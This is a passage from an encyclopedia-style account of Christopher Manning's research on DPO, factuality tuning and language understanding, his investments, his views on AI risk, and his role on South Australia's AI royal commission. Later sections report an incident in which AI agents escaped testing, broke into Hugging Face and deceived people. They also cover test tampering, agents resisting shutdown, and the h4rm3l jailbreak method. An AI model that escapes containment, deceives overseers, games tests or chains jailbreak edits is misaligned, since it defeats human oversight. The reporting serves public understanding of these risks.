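GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones in about 61% of cases, compared with 57% for PPO's, with each method at its best setting. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. On news articles, which were absent from DPO's preference data, its summaries beat the human-written ones in 36% of comparisons, while PPO's did so in 26%.

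GPT-4 rated long, repetitive summaries higher than people did unless its instructions mentioned concision. Without that instruction, it picked DPO over PPO only 47% of the time, which would reverse the result. The human figure of 58% comes from 272 responses, so its sampling error is about six points either way.

For dialogue, the group tested DPO on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, using 170,000 conversations that Anthropic had collected. DPO did about as well as generating 128 answers and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest, a method far too slow for ordinary use. The group could not make a good comparison with PPO, because the only PPO model available did no better than the untuned one. DPO is much easier to run than RLHF, and the results support the claim that it performs as well on models of up to 6 billion parameters, but they are weaker evidence that it performs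 better.

### Weaknesses and later use

The loss depends only on the margin between the two answers. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 give the same 0.5 as +2 and −3, although in the first case the preferred answer has become less likely than it was at the start. Training can therefore make preferred answers less likely, as long as the probability of rejected answers falls faster, and the freed probability may go to answers that nobody has rated.

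DPO also learns from a fixed set of pairs, while RLHF scores new answers as the model changes. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that performance fell slightly late in training and wondered whether their model was exploiting flaws in its implicit reward. DPO assumes that one answer in each pair is better, so other researchers adapted it in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) to handle pairs that people judge equally good.

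By 2025 DPO was a standard technique. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, teaches it as an alternative to RLHF, on the grounds that a good reward model is hard to train and a bad one can spoil the result. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with simpler and more stable training. Meta used DPO on its Llama 3 models in 2024. DPO has not replaced reinforcement learning, which the leading labs use heavily for mathematics and programming, where a program can check each new attempt.

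Neither method can correct people's preferences. If people choose a confident false answer over a hesitant true one, DPO will train the model to give confident false answers.

### Tuning for facts

One remedy is to replace people's preferences with a measure of accuracy. Joint first authors Katherine Tian and Mitchell, with Manning, Finn and others, did this using DPO in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023). Professional fact-checkers needed about nine minutes for one short biography, which made checking by hand too expensive, so the group automated it in two ways.

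The first checks answers against Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 splits an answer into single claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951", and a smaller model checks whether the Wikipedia article supports each one. This check is the textual entailment problem that Manning and MacCartney worked on in 2008. The answer's score is the share of its claims that the article supports.

The second method needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question ("What year was Yo-Yo Ma born?"), and a language model answers it 20 times. If 18 of the answers agree, the claim scores 0.9. The method relies on the finding that a model's answers tend to be consistent when they are right and to vary when the model is guessing.

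Tian and colleagues had a model write ten biographies each of 296 well-known people, and six answers to each of six questions about 150 medical conditions. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, and in each pair the one with the higher score counts as preferred. They tested the tuned models on 59 other people and 50 other conditions. These are the results for the version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, in average claims per answer:

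| Model | Biographies: right / wrong | Share right | Medical answers: right / wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's chat version | 19.0 / 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 / 5.5 | 63.6% |
| Fine-tuned without preferences | 12.2 / 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 / 6.8 | 63.5% |
| DPO with Wikipedia scores | 17.1 / 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 78.3% |
| DPO with confidence scores | 11.3 / 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 / 4.8 | 70.4% |

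After tuning with Wikipedia scores, the model's share of false claims was 58% lower than that of Meta's chat version for biographies and 40% lower for medical answers. The comparison is a little unfair to Meta, whose model has to handle every kind of request. When the group tuned the chat version itself, accuracy rose by less, to 83.1% for biographies and 68.2% for medical answers. Tuning with confidence scores worked less well, partly because the model also gave fewer correct facts.

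The same Wikipedia checker supplied the training signal and graded the results, so the model might have learned to score well on the checker without becoming more accurate. To test this, Tian and colleagues paid people to check answers from the older Llama 1. In these human checks, accuracy rose from 58% to 85% on biographies and from 66% to 84% on medical questions, so most of the improvement was real. The group did not test models larger than 7 billion parameters.

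*Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) reports that fine-tuning a model on questions about facts it already knew well made it more accurate. Fine-tuning on obscure facts made it less accurate, and it got some questions wrong that it could otherwise have answered.

### Do language models understand?

Researchers have long disagreed about whether a model can know what words mean. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that it can't if it is trained only on text, in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between form and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. A model trained only on text is given only form, and they argue that no amount of form can reveal what the speaker intends.

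In their best-known example, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is very good at patterns and learns to predict what each person will reply. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of them. It handles small talk well, and when the other person describes a new coconut catapult, it can offer the sort of praise that earlier inventions received. But when a bear attacks and the person asks how to fight it off with some sticks, the octopus can't help, because nothing in the messages connected the word "stick" with actual sticks.

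In their view, more messages of the same kind would not fix this, and the earlier conversations are poor evidence of understanding. People readily find meaning in fluent text, and the islander was supplying the meaning for both sides.

Manning replied in the essay *Human Language Understanding and Reasoning* (2022), rejecting the definition. He thinks a word's meaning lies in a network of connections to objects or other words, and that understanding comes in degrees. His example is the shehnai, an Indian wind instrument. Someone who has held one has a fair idea of what the word means, and someone who has also heard one has a better idea. Someone who has only read that it resembles an oboe and that musicians play it at weddings also understands something, including things that the person who held it may not know. By this standard, language models learn meanings, though incomplete ones that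 pictures and sounds would improve.

The main question is whether connections among words are enough for understanding if none of them leads outside language. Bender and Koller can grant that a model has a rich network of these connections and still compare it to a dictionary in a language one doesn't speak, where every definition leads only to more unknown words. The best answer is that people wrote the text about a shared world, so its patterns reflect how bears and sticks behave. Hewitt and Manning's probe gives some support to the idea that models recover hidden structure from raw text, but the structure it found was grammatical and doesn't connect words to the world.

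Current models give sensible advice about bears and sticks, so the octopus thought experiment was a poor prediction of what such systems could do. This doesn't refute its argument about the word "meaning", because Bender and Koller never accepted good answers as proof that a system had learned meaning. But the argument applies to fewer systems than in 2020. Bender and Koller allowed that a model might learn meaning if its training included more than form, and developers now train models on images, the results of running code and human judgments of what makes a good answer.

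Manning has kept returning to the question in talks. In the keynote *Meaning and Intelligence in Language Models* (2024), he asked why almost nobody at a 1993 conference was working on language models. AIML (2025), a machine learning institute in Adelaide, hosted a later version that also covered how to steer models towards good answers. In a keynote at BayLearn, a machine learning symposium, he stressed systematic generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned to new combinations, as a reason to keep looking for alternatives to current network designs.

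His fullest recent statement is in Latent Space's *Moonlake*, a podcast interview from April 2026. In it he argued against Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer and friend who, he said, has "never appreciated the power of language". By Manning's account, LeCun sees vision as the basis of intelligence and language as a narrow channel between people. Manning replied that chimpanzees also see well, remember well and make simple tools. He thinks humans pulled so far ahead because language gave them symbols to reason with, and he calls language a "cognitive tool", a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The comparison is weaker evidence than he suggests, because human brains are also about three times as large as chimpanzees'.

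LeCun also holds that a model that produces one word after another can't have a consistent picture of the world. Manning was not convinced. He said that although the words come out in sequence, the model's weights, its internal settings, act together and could serve as such a picture. He called this plausible but did not say that anyone had shown it.

### AIX Ventures, Moonlake AI and Stanford

Manning also invests in AI companies. He has been a partner in AIX Ventures since Shaun Johnson and Richard Socher, Manning's former doctoral student, launched it in 2021. The first fund, of $50 million, was for pre-seed and seed-stage start-ups, which may not yet have a product. Its other investing partners included Pieter Abbeel, a robotics researcher, and Anthony Goldbloom, who founded the data science site Kaggle. AIX Ventures says its second fund is $202 million. Manning helps to find start-ups,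 decide on investments and mentor founders, according to his biographies on the Stanford NLP Group site. His title there changed from investing partner to general partner during 2025.

The firm's investments include Moonlake AI, where Manning also works. Enterprise AI World's *Moonlake AI Emerges from Stealth with $28M Seed* lists AIX among the backers, along with Threshold and Nvidia's venture arm. Manning knew the founders from Stanford, where one of them had worked with him.

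Moonlake builds software that turns a written request into an interactive world, such as a game or a place to train robots. If a user requests a bowling game, its main model works out that the ball must knock down the pins, the pins must make a noise, and the score must rise by the number of pins that fall. It then writes the game using existing tools, including a physics engine, which calculates how objects move. A second model can make the picture look like a photograph without changing what happens in the game.

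The design follows from Manning's views on language. He told Latent Space that a system has a model of the world only if it can predict what an action will change, perhaps minutes later. Online video is a poor source for this because it rarely records which actions people took. He said that working with symbols instead of pixels might need only a hundred-thousandth of the data, but he gave no measurements to support the figure. He also said that in models combining vision and language, language does "90% of the work" and vision "barely works". This is too harsh, since some of these models can already operate a computer from screenshots. He was also speaking for a company that sells an alternative.

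When Manning became a royal commissioner in October 2026, Information Age's *South Australia names AI Royal Commission panel* (2026) described him as a Stanford professor, a general partner at AIX and a distinguished member of the technical staff at Moonlake. His position at Stanford seems to have changed that year. In June, his home page at Stanford Computer Science still listed him as a full professor, though he was not taking new students, and the last year listed for his NLP course was 2024. By October, Stanford University's *Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI)* directory listed him as emeritus.

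## Views on AI risk and regulation, and the South Australian inquiry (2023–2026)

Manning has said far more in public about how language models work than about how they might affect the world. The main sources for his views on AI risk and regulation are two remarks from 2023, both in other people's words, and a talk he gave in Singapore in April 2025. The talk, the most recent detailed account of his views, came about a year and a half before he became a royal commissioner, and before the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments.

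### Two remarks from 2023

The Australian Financial Review's *This Aussie Professor is an AI Legend. ChatGPT Shocked Even Him* reported that Manning thought generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text or images, would inevitably cause a boom in misinformation. He also warned regulators against acting too early and stifling innovation. The two positions are compatible, since a law written for the chatbots of 2023 could have missed the agents that followed. But if the misinformation is certain to come, waiting also leaves people exposed to it. AIX Ventures, Manning's investment firm, carries the opening of the article on its website.

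The second remark comes from a letter by Andrew Ng. In mid-2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, signed it. Ng (2023) replied in *Existential Risk?* that he struggled to see how AI could cause human extinction, and cited Manning among those who had pushed back. Ng wrote that Manning had pointed to a large, quiet majority in the AI community who build useful software, do not share the views of the loud "AI Safety crowd", and believe that people can mitigate the risks.

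A survey from the same year gives a rough test of this. Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet the median researcher put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, at 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. Between 38% and 51% gave an outcome that bad at least a 10% chance.

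So Manning was right that most researchers were optimists, but wrong if he meant that they dismissed the danger. Someone can believe in a 5% chance of extinction and still spend every working day on useful software. The survey's results may be skewed, because only about 15% of the people invited took part and worried researchers may have been more likely to answer. The survey supports Manning on misinformation, since 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information by AI deserved substantial or extreme concern.

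### The talk in Singapore

Manning spoke at the Large Model Safety Workshop on 23 April 2025. Stanford Linguistics' *Manning in Singapore* (2025) lists his talk as "Large Model Safety: The Narrow Path between Cavalier Building and Paralyzing Fear". The arguments below come from an attendee's published notes, so the emphasis may sometimes be the note-taker's.

Manning's example of cavalier building was a speech at the Paris AI summit that February, in which JD Vance, the US vice-president, promised that the American government would not hold AI back. His example of paralysing fear was *AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others, published three weeks before the workshop. In the scenario, AI systems outperform people at everything, and humanity may lose control of them by the end of 2027. In one ending, they build a robot economy and kill everyone with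 a bioweapon. Manning called both positions extremes and divided the risks between them into three classes.

Developers can directly reduce some risks, including harmful answers and false ones. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users get around the refusals with "jailbreaks", prompts that disguise the request. Manning had co-authored *h4rm3l* (2024), which treats a jailbreak as a chain of small changes to a request, such as paraphrasing it, encoding it or putting it in a story. The number of possible chains grows exponentially with their length. With a hypothetical 20 possible changes, there would be 20⁵, or 3.2 million, chains of five. Developers can block the attacks on a published list, but a program can keep generating new ones. Long chains also work better on large models, because models with about 8 billion parameters can't follow them.

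Manning concluded that developers may never make language models fully safe in this sense, and that this hardly matters as long as ordinary users rarely see harmful output. He thought society should control harm after a model has produced its output. This is reasonable for a chatbot, because someone who gets a recipe for a poison still has to buy the ingredients and use them, which gives suppliers and police a chance to intervene. It is much less reassuring for an agent, which can run programs and use the internet by itself. An agent that breaks into a computer system does harm as soon as it acts.

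On false answers, he cited *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), another paper he had co-authored. It found that legal research tools from two large publishers hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, even though they look up documents before answering. He blamed part of the problem on preference tuning, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. His remedy was the factuality tuning he had worked on with Tian and colleagues. The attendee recorded that it consistently cuts errors by more than half, but in that study it did so only for biographies, not for medical answers.

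He also mentioned "self-destructing" models, which are meant to resist adaptation to harmful tasks while remaining easy to adapt to harmless ones. In *Self-Destructing Models* (2023), Peter Henderson, Manning and colleagues trained a small language model that could still learn to identify people's professions from text but largely failed to learn to identify their gender. This small demonstration fell far short of preventing weapon makers from using a large open model.

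**Risks to the stability of society.** Manning thought people discussed this class of risk least and should worry about it a great deal. He argued that models were getting much better at hard questions while the cost of running them fell steeply. Cheaper AI would increase demand, and companies would use it for work they were paying people to do. New jobs might appear, but people would take time to move into them, so unemployment could stay high for years.

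Meanwhile, the owners of capital do better. Manning drew on the economist Thomas Piketty, who argues that wealth concentrates when *r*, the rate of return on capital, is higher than *g*, the growth rate of the economy. If *r* is 5% and *g* is 2%, a family that reinvests all its returns will have 4.3 times its original fortune after 30 years, while the economy will be 1.8 times as large. Relative to the economy, the family's fortune will be about 2.4 times its original size.

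The usual objection is that *r* falls as capital accumulates, because there are only so many workers to operate the machines. AI weakens this objection because it can do some of that work. Manning expected the short-term result to be social dislocation, populist uprisings and violence.

The evidence so far supports the first part of this argument better than the last. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. One would expect this if companies were giving beginners' work to AI, although other causes could contribute. The economists did not find that workers in general were losing their jobs, and mass unemployment and the unrest that Manning feared remain predictions.

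This was also probably not the least discussed risk. Ng's letter had listed job displacement and concentration of power two years earlier, and 71% of the researchers in Grace's survey thought that AI's effect on inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern. Manning's complaint makes more sense as a comment on AI safety workshops, where most talks were about attacks and proofs.

**"Science fiction" and existential risks.** Manning said that scenarios like *AI 2027* follow old science-fiction plots. As evidence of exaggeration, he mentioned a humanoid robot race that had gone badly, apparently the Beijing half-marathon four days earlier, which most of the robots failed to finish. He thought that LeCun underestimated language models, and that technology executives such as Eric Schmidt and Mark Zuckerberg overestimated them by treating test scores as if they were effects on the world.

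Manning did not expect a singularity in this decade or the next, and thought one might never come. In a singularity, AI would improve itself faster and faster until people could no longer follow or control it. If one did come, he thought it would take decades.

### Has the forecast held up?

The part about programming has held up least well. Manning accepted that AI would take over some of the work, and gave the example of Amazon using it to update old code from one version of Java to another. He said it made junior developers 26% faster and senior developers only slightly faster.

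Fifteen months later, Jarred Sumner (2026) described a far larger job of the same kind in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. One engineer supervising Anthropic's model Claude took 11 days to move Bun, a program for running JavaScript with about 535,000 lines of code, from the language Zig to Rust. Anthropic owns Bun, so it had an interest in a good result, but the gap between 26% and the work of a whole team is too wide to be a matter of presentation. In Manning's defence, a rewrite is an unusually clear task, because the old program shows exactly what the new one must do.

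The singularity depends on whether AI speeds up AI research. METR, which evaluates AI systems, studied this using Anthropic's internal data in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate in detail.

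A doubling is a large change, but it could lead to several different futures. Suppose that a step forward used to take 24 months and now takes 12:

- If every step halves the time for the next one, the steps take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on. However many there are, they fit into 24 months. This is the singularity.
- If every step takes 12 months, progress is twice as fast as before but doesn't run away.
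- If each step is harder than the last and AI only partly makes up for it, progress slows down again.

METR's estimate doesn't settle which of these is happening, but it does show that the feedback Manning treated as remote had begun within eighteen months of his talk. "Not this decade" may still prove right, with three years to go. Ruling out the 2030s as well requires much more confidence than the evidence supports. Even the researchers in Grace's survey, answering in 2023, gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 10% chance by 2027.

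### The case against Manning, and his best reply

Yoshua Bengio spoke at the same workshop in Singapore and took nearly the opposite view. His talk shared its title with *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a paper he wrote with colleagues that year. The paper notes that companies are building agents, systems that make plans and act on them. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, since both help it reach the goal. Developers can't yet choose an agent's goals precisely, and a capable agent with the wrong goals has a reason to hide them. Bengio instead proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions, with honest estimates of its uncertainty, but has no goals to pursue in the world. Developers could also use it to block an agent's riskier actions.

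Paul Christiano's warning is closer to Manning's research, because Christiano helped to develop RLHF, the method that DPO simplifies. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards a model for a high score and not for helping. A model told to make a program pass its tests can repair the program or tamper with the tests, and both earn the same score if nobody notices the tampering. A model that learns to tamper with tests may apply the same habit to the people supervising it. Those three years fall within the decade for which Manning ruled out a singularity, but a takeover wouldn't require a singularity, only systems capable enough to escape control.

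There is now some evidence of the behaviour that Bengio and Christiano describe. Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?* reports a September 2026 discussion among three of Manning's Stanford colleagues. They discussed an incident in which OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Diyi Yang, a computer scientist, said that hundreds of agents had worked together over an extended period. The agents seemed aware that people might detect them and took steps to deceive those people. Rob Reich, a political scientist, was more troubled by the deception than by the teamwork and saw "genuine cause for concern".

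Manning's best reply would be that a capability in a laboratory does not immediately affect the world. *What will be left for us to work on?*, an essay on the website AI as Normal Technology, makes this argument by comparing AI with electricity. Scientists discovered the principles, then inventors turned them into appliances, which people gradually adopted. AI models may improve quickly while their application and adoption take longer, leaving time to notice and fix problems. Manning could add that the Hugging Face break-in was a failure of containment, that people discovered it, and that engineers can build better containment.

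The reply works well against *AI 2027*'s robot economy, which would need factories, materials and customers, but less well against Bengio and Christiano, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during testing, before anyone had to adopt them. It also weakens the case for Manning's own priorities, because if AI spreads slowly enough to make existential risk remote, workers also get more time to adjust, and the unrest he feared becomes less likely.

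### Is it still too early to regulate?

Manning's advice to regulators was about timing, so events since 2023 bear on it. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that the most capable models are advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks. It found that British law lacks, among other things, powers to inspect models and stop dangerous systems, independent checks on companies' safety claims, and compulsory incident reporting.

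The committee also disputed the trade-off between regulation and innovation. It wants AI to spread throughout the British economy, and argued that this won't happen if people don't trust AI. In its view, agents that broke out of tests and got into government systems had already damaged that trust. This is a good answer to the fear of stifling innovation, at least for rules about testing and reporting. The best reason for waiting in 2023 was that legislators would have had to guess what the next product would be, and such rules don't require that.

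Manning's Stanford colleagues also favoured independent testing and more openness from companies, but thought competition between companies and between countries would make a simple pause difficult. Manning was not on the panel.

### The Royal Commission

A royal commission is the most formal kind of public inquiry in Australia. The government chooses the commissioners and sets their questions, the commissioners investigate independently, and the government then decides whether to follow their recommendations. Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, announced one on AI on 10 August 2026, after meeting OpenAI, Anthropic and Apple on a trip to the United States. According to SBS News' *Australia is getting its first major inquiry into AI* (2026), he said the country was at a "fork in the road" and could either let the industry develop unchecked or make sure it put people first.

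*Royal Commission into Artificial Intelligence announced* (2026), from South Australia's Department of the Premier and Cabinet, dates the appointments to 1 October. Iain Ross, the chair, is an economist and former Federal Court judge who once helped to lead Australia's trade union federation and later ran the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal. Kate Pounder was the first chief executive of the Tech Council of Australia, which represents the industry. Manning is the only one of the three who has built AI systems professionally. The department calls him the lead AI researcher at Stanford, which overstates his position, since he no longer runs the university's AI laboratory.

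The terms of reference are broad. According to The Queenslander's *Former judge selected as nation-first AI probe boots up* (2026), the commissioners must examine:

- how AI could raise productivity and make the state's industries more competitive
- what laws and policies would encourage safe and responsible development and use
- how AI will affect employment and workplaces, and how to soften the effects
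- how schools should use it
- what it may do to public trust, civic life and democracy.

Information Age reports that the inquiry also covers the use of AI in the public service and in simplifying the state's own regulations. The commissioners must consider the need for practical action in the short to medium term.

This list is close to the second of Manning's three classes, the risks to society that he thought people neglected. The wording on safe development could allow the inquiry to consider loss of control, but the reported terms don't mention it. The state government also has little power over that risk, because it runs schools, hospitals and public services but no leading AI laboratory is based in the state.

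The inquiry does not cover data centres or other AI infrastructure. In August, The Nightly's *South Australia unveils landmark AI royal commission* had reported that the inquiry would look at AI's relationship with water and energy use. Data centres were already a local dispute. Firmus Technologies, an AI infrastructure company, had bought land at Tailem Bend and Port Augusta in May, and a petition to keep data centres out of the state followed in June. Malinauskas called data centres "simply an infrastructure play" and said that how society used AI mattered more.

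The commission will cost up to A$3 million. When Malinauskas announced the inquiry, he called the cost "chicken feed" compared with what AI could cost society. Ashton Hurn, the state's Liberal leader, called the inquiry a "$3 million headline" in InDaily's *SA govt spearheads AI Royal Commission as cost questioned* (2026). Hurn said a parliamentary committee had already studied the subject and made 15 recommendations, including one for national AI laws, and asked how many the government had carried out. The state's union body supported the inquiry, citing a poll in which 53% of workers expected AI to make the job market worse within three to five years.

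Kate Chaney, an independent member of the federal parliament, raised a different objection, telling a radio programme that a royal commission was "very slow", Cyber Daily reported. The final report is due by 1 July 2027, nine months after the inquiry's start. That is quick for a royal commission, but a lot can change in that time, as Bun's 11-day rewrite suggests. The government has said that it won't delay any state AI rules or policies while waiting for the report. Before reporting, the commissioners plan to take public submissions, run surveys, and hold community forums and industry roundtables.

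Two of the three commissioners have ties to AI companies. Manning will help recommend rules for an industry in which he has a financial interest through AIX Ventures and Moonlake AI. Pounder has worked with OpenAI, which signed an agreement with the state in August on AI skills, research and investment. When the department announced the appointments, it mentioned Pounder's work with OpenAI, but for Manning it listed only his academic positions and standing.
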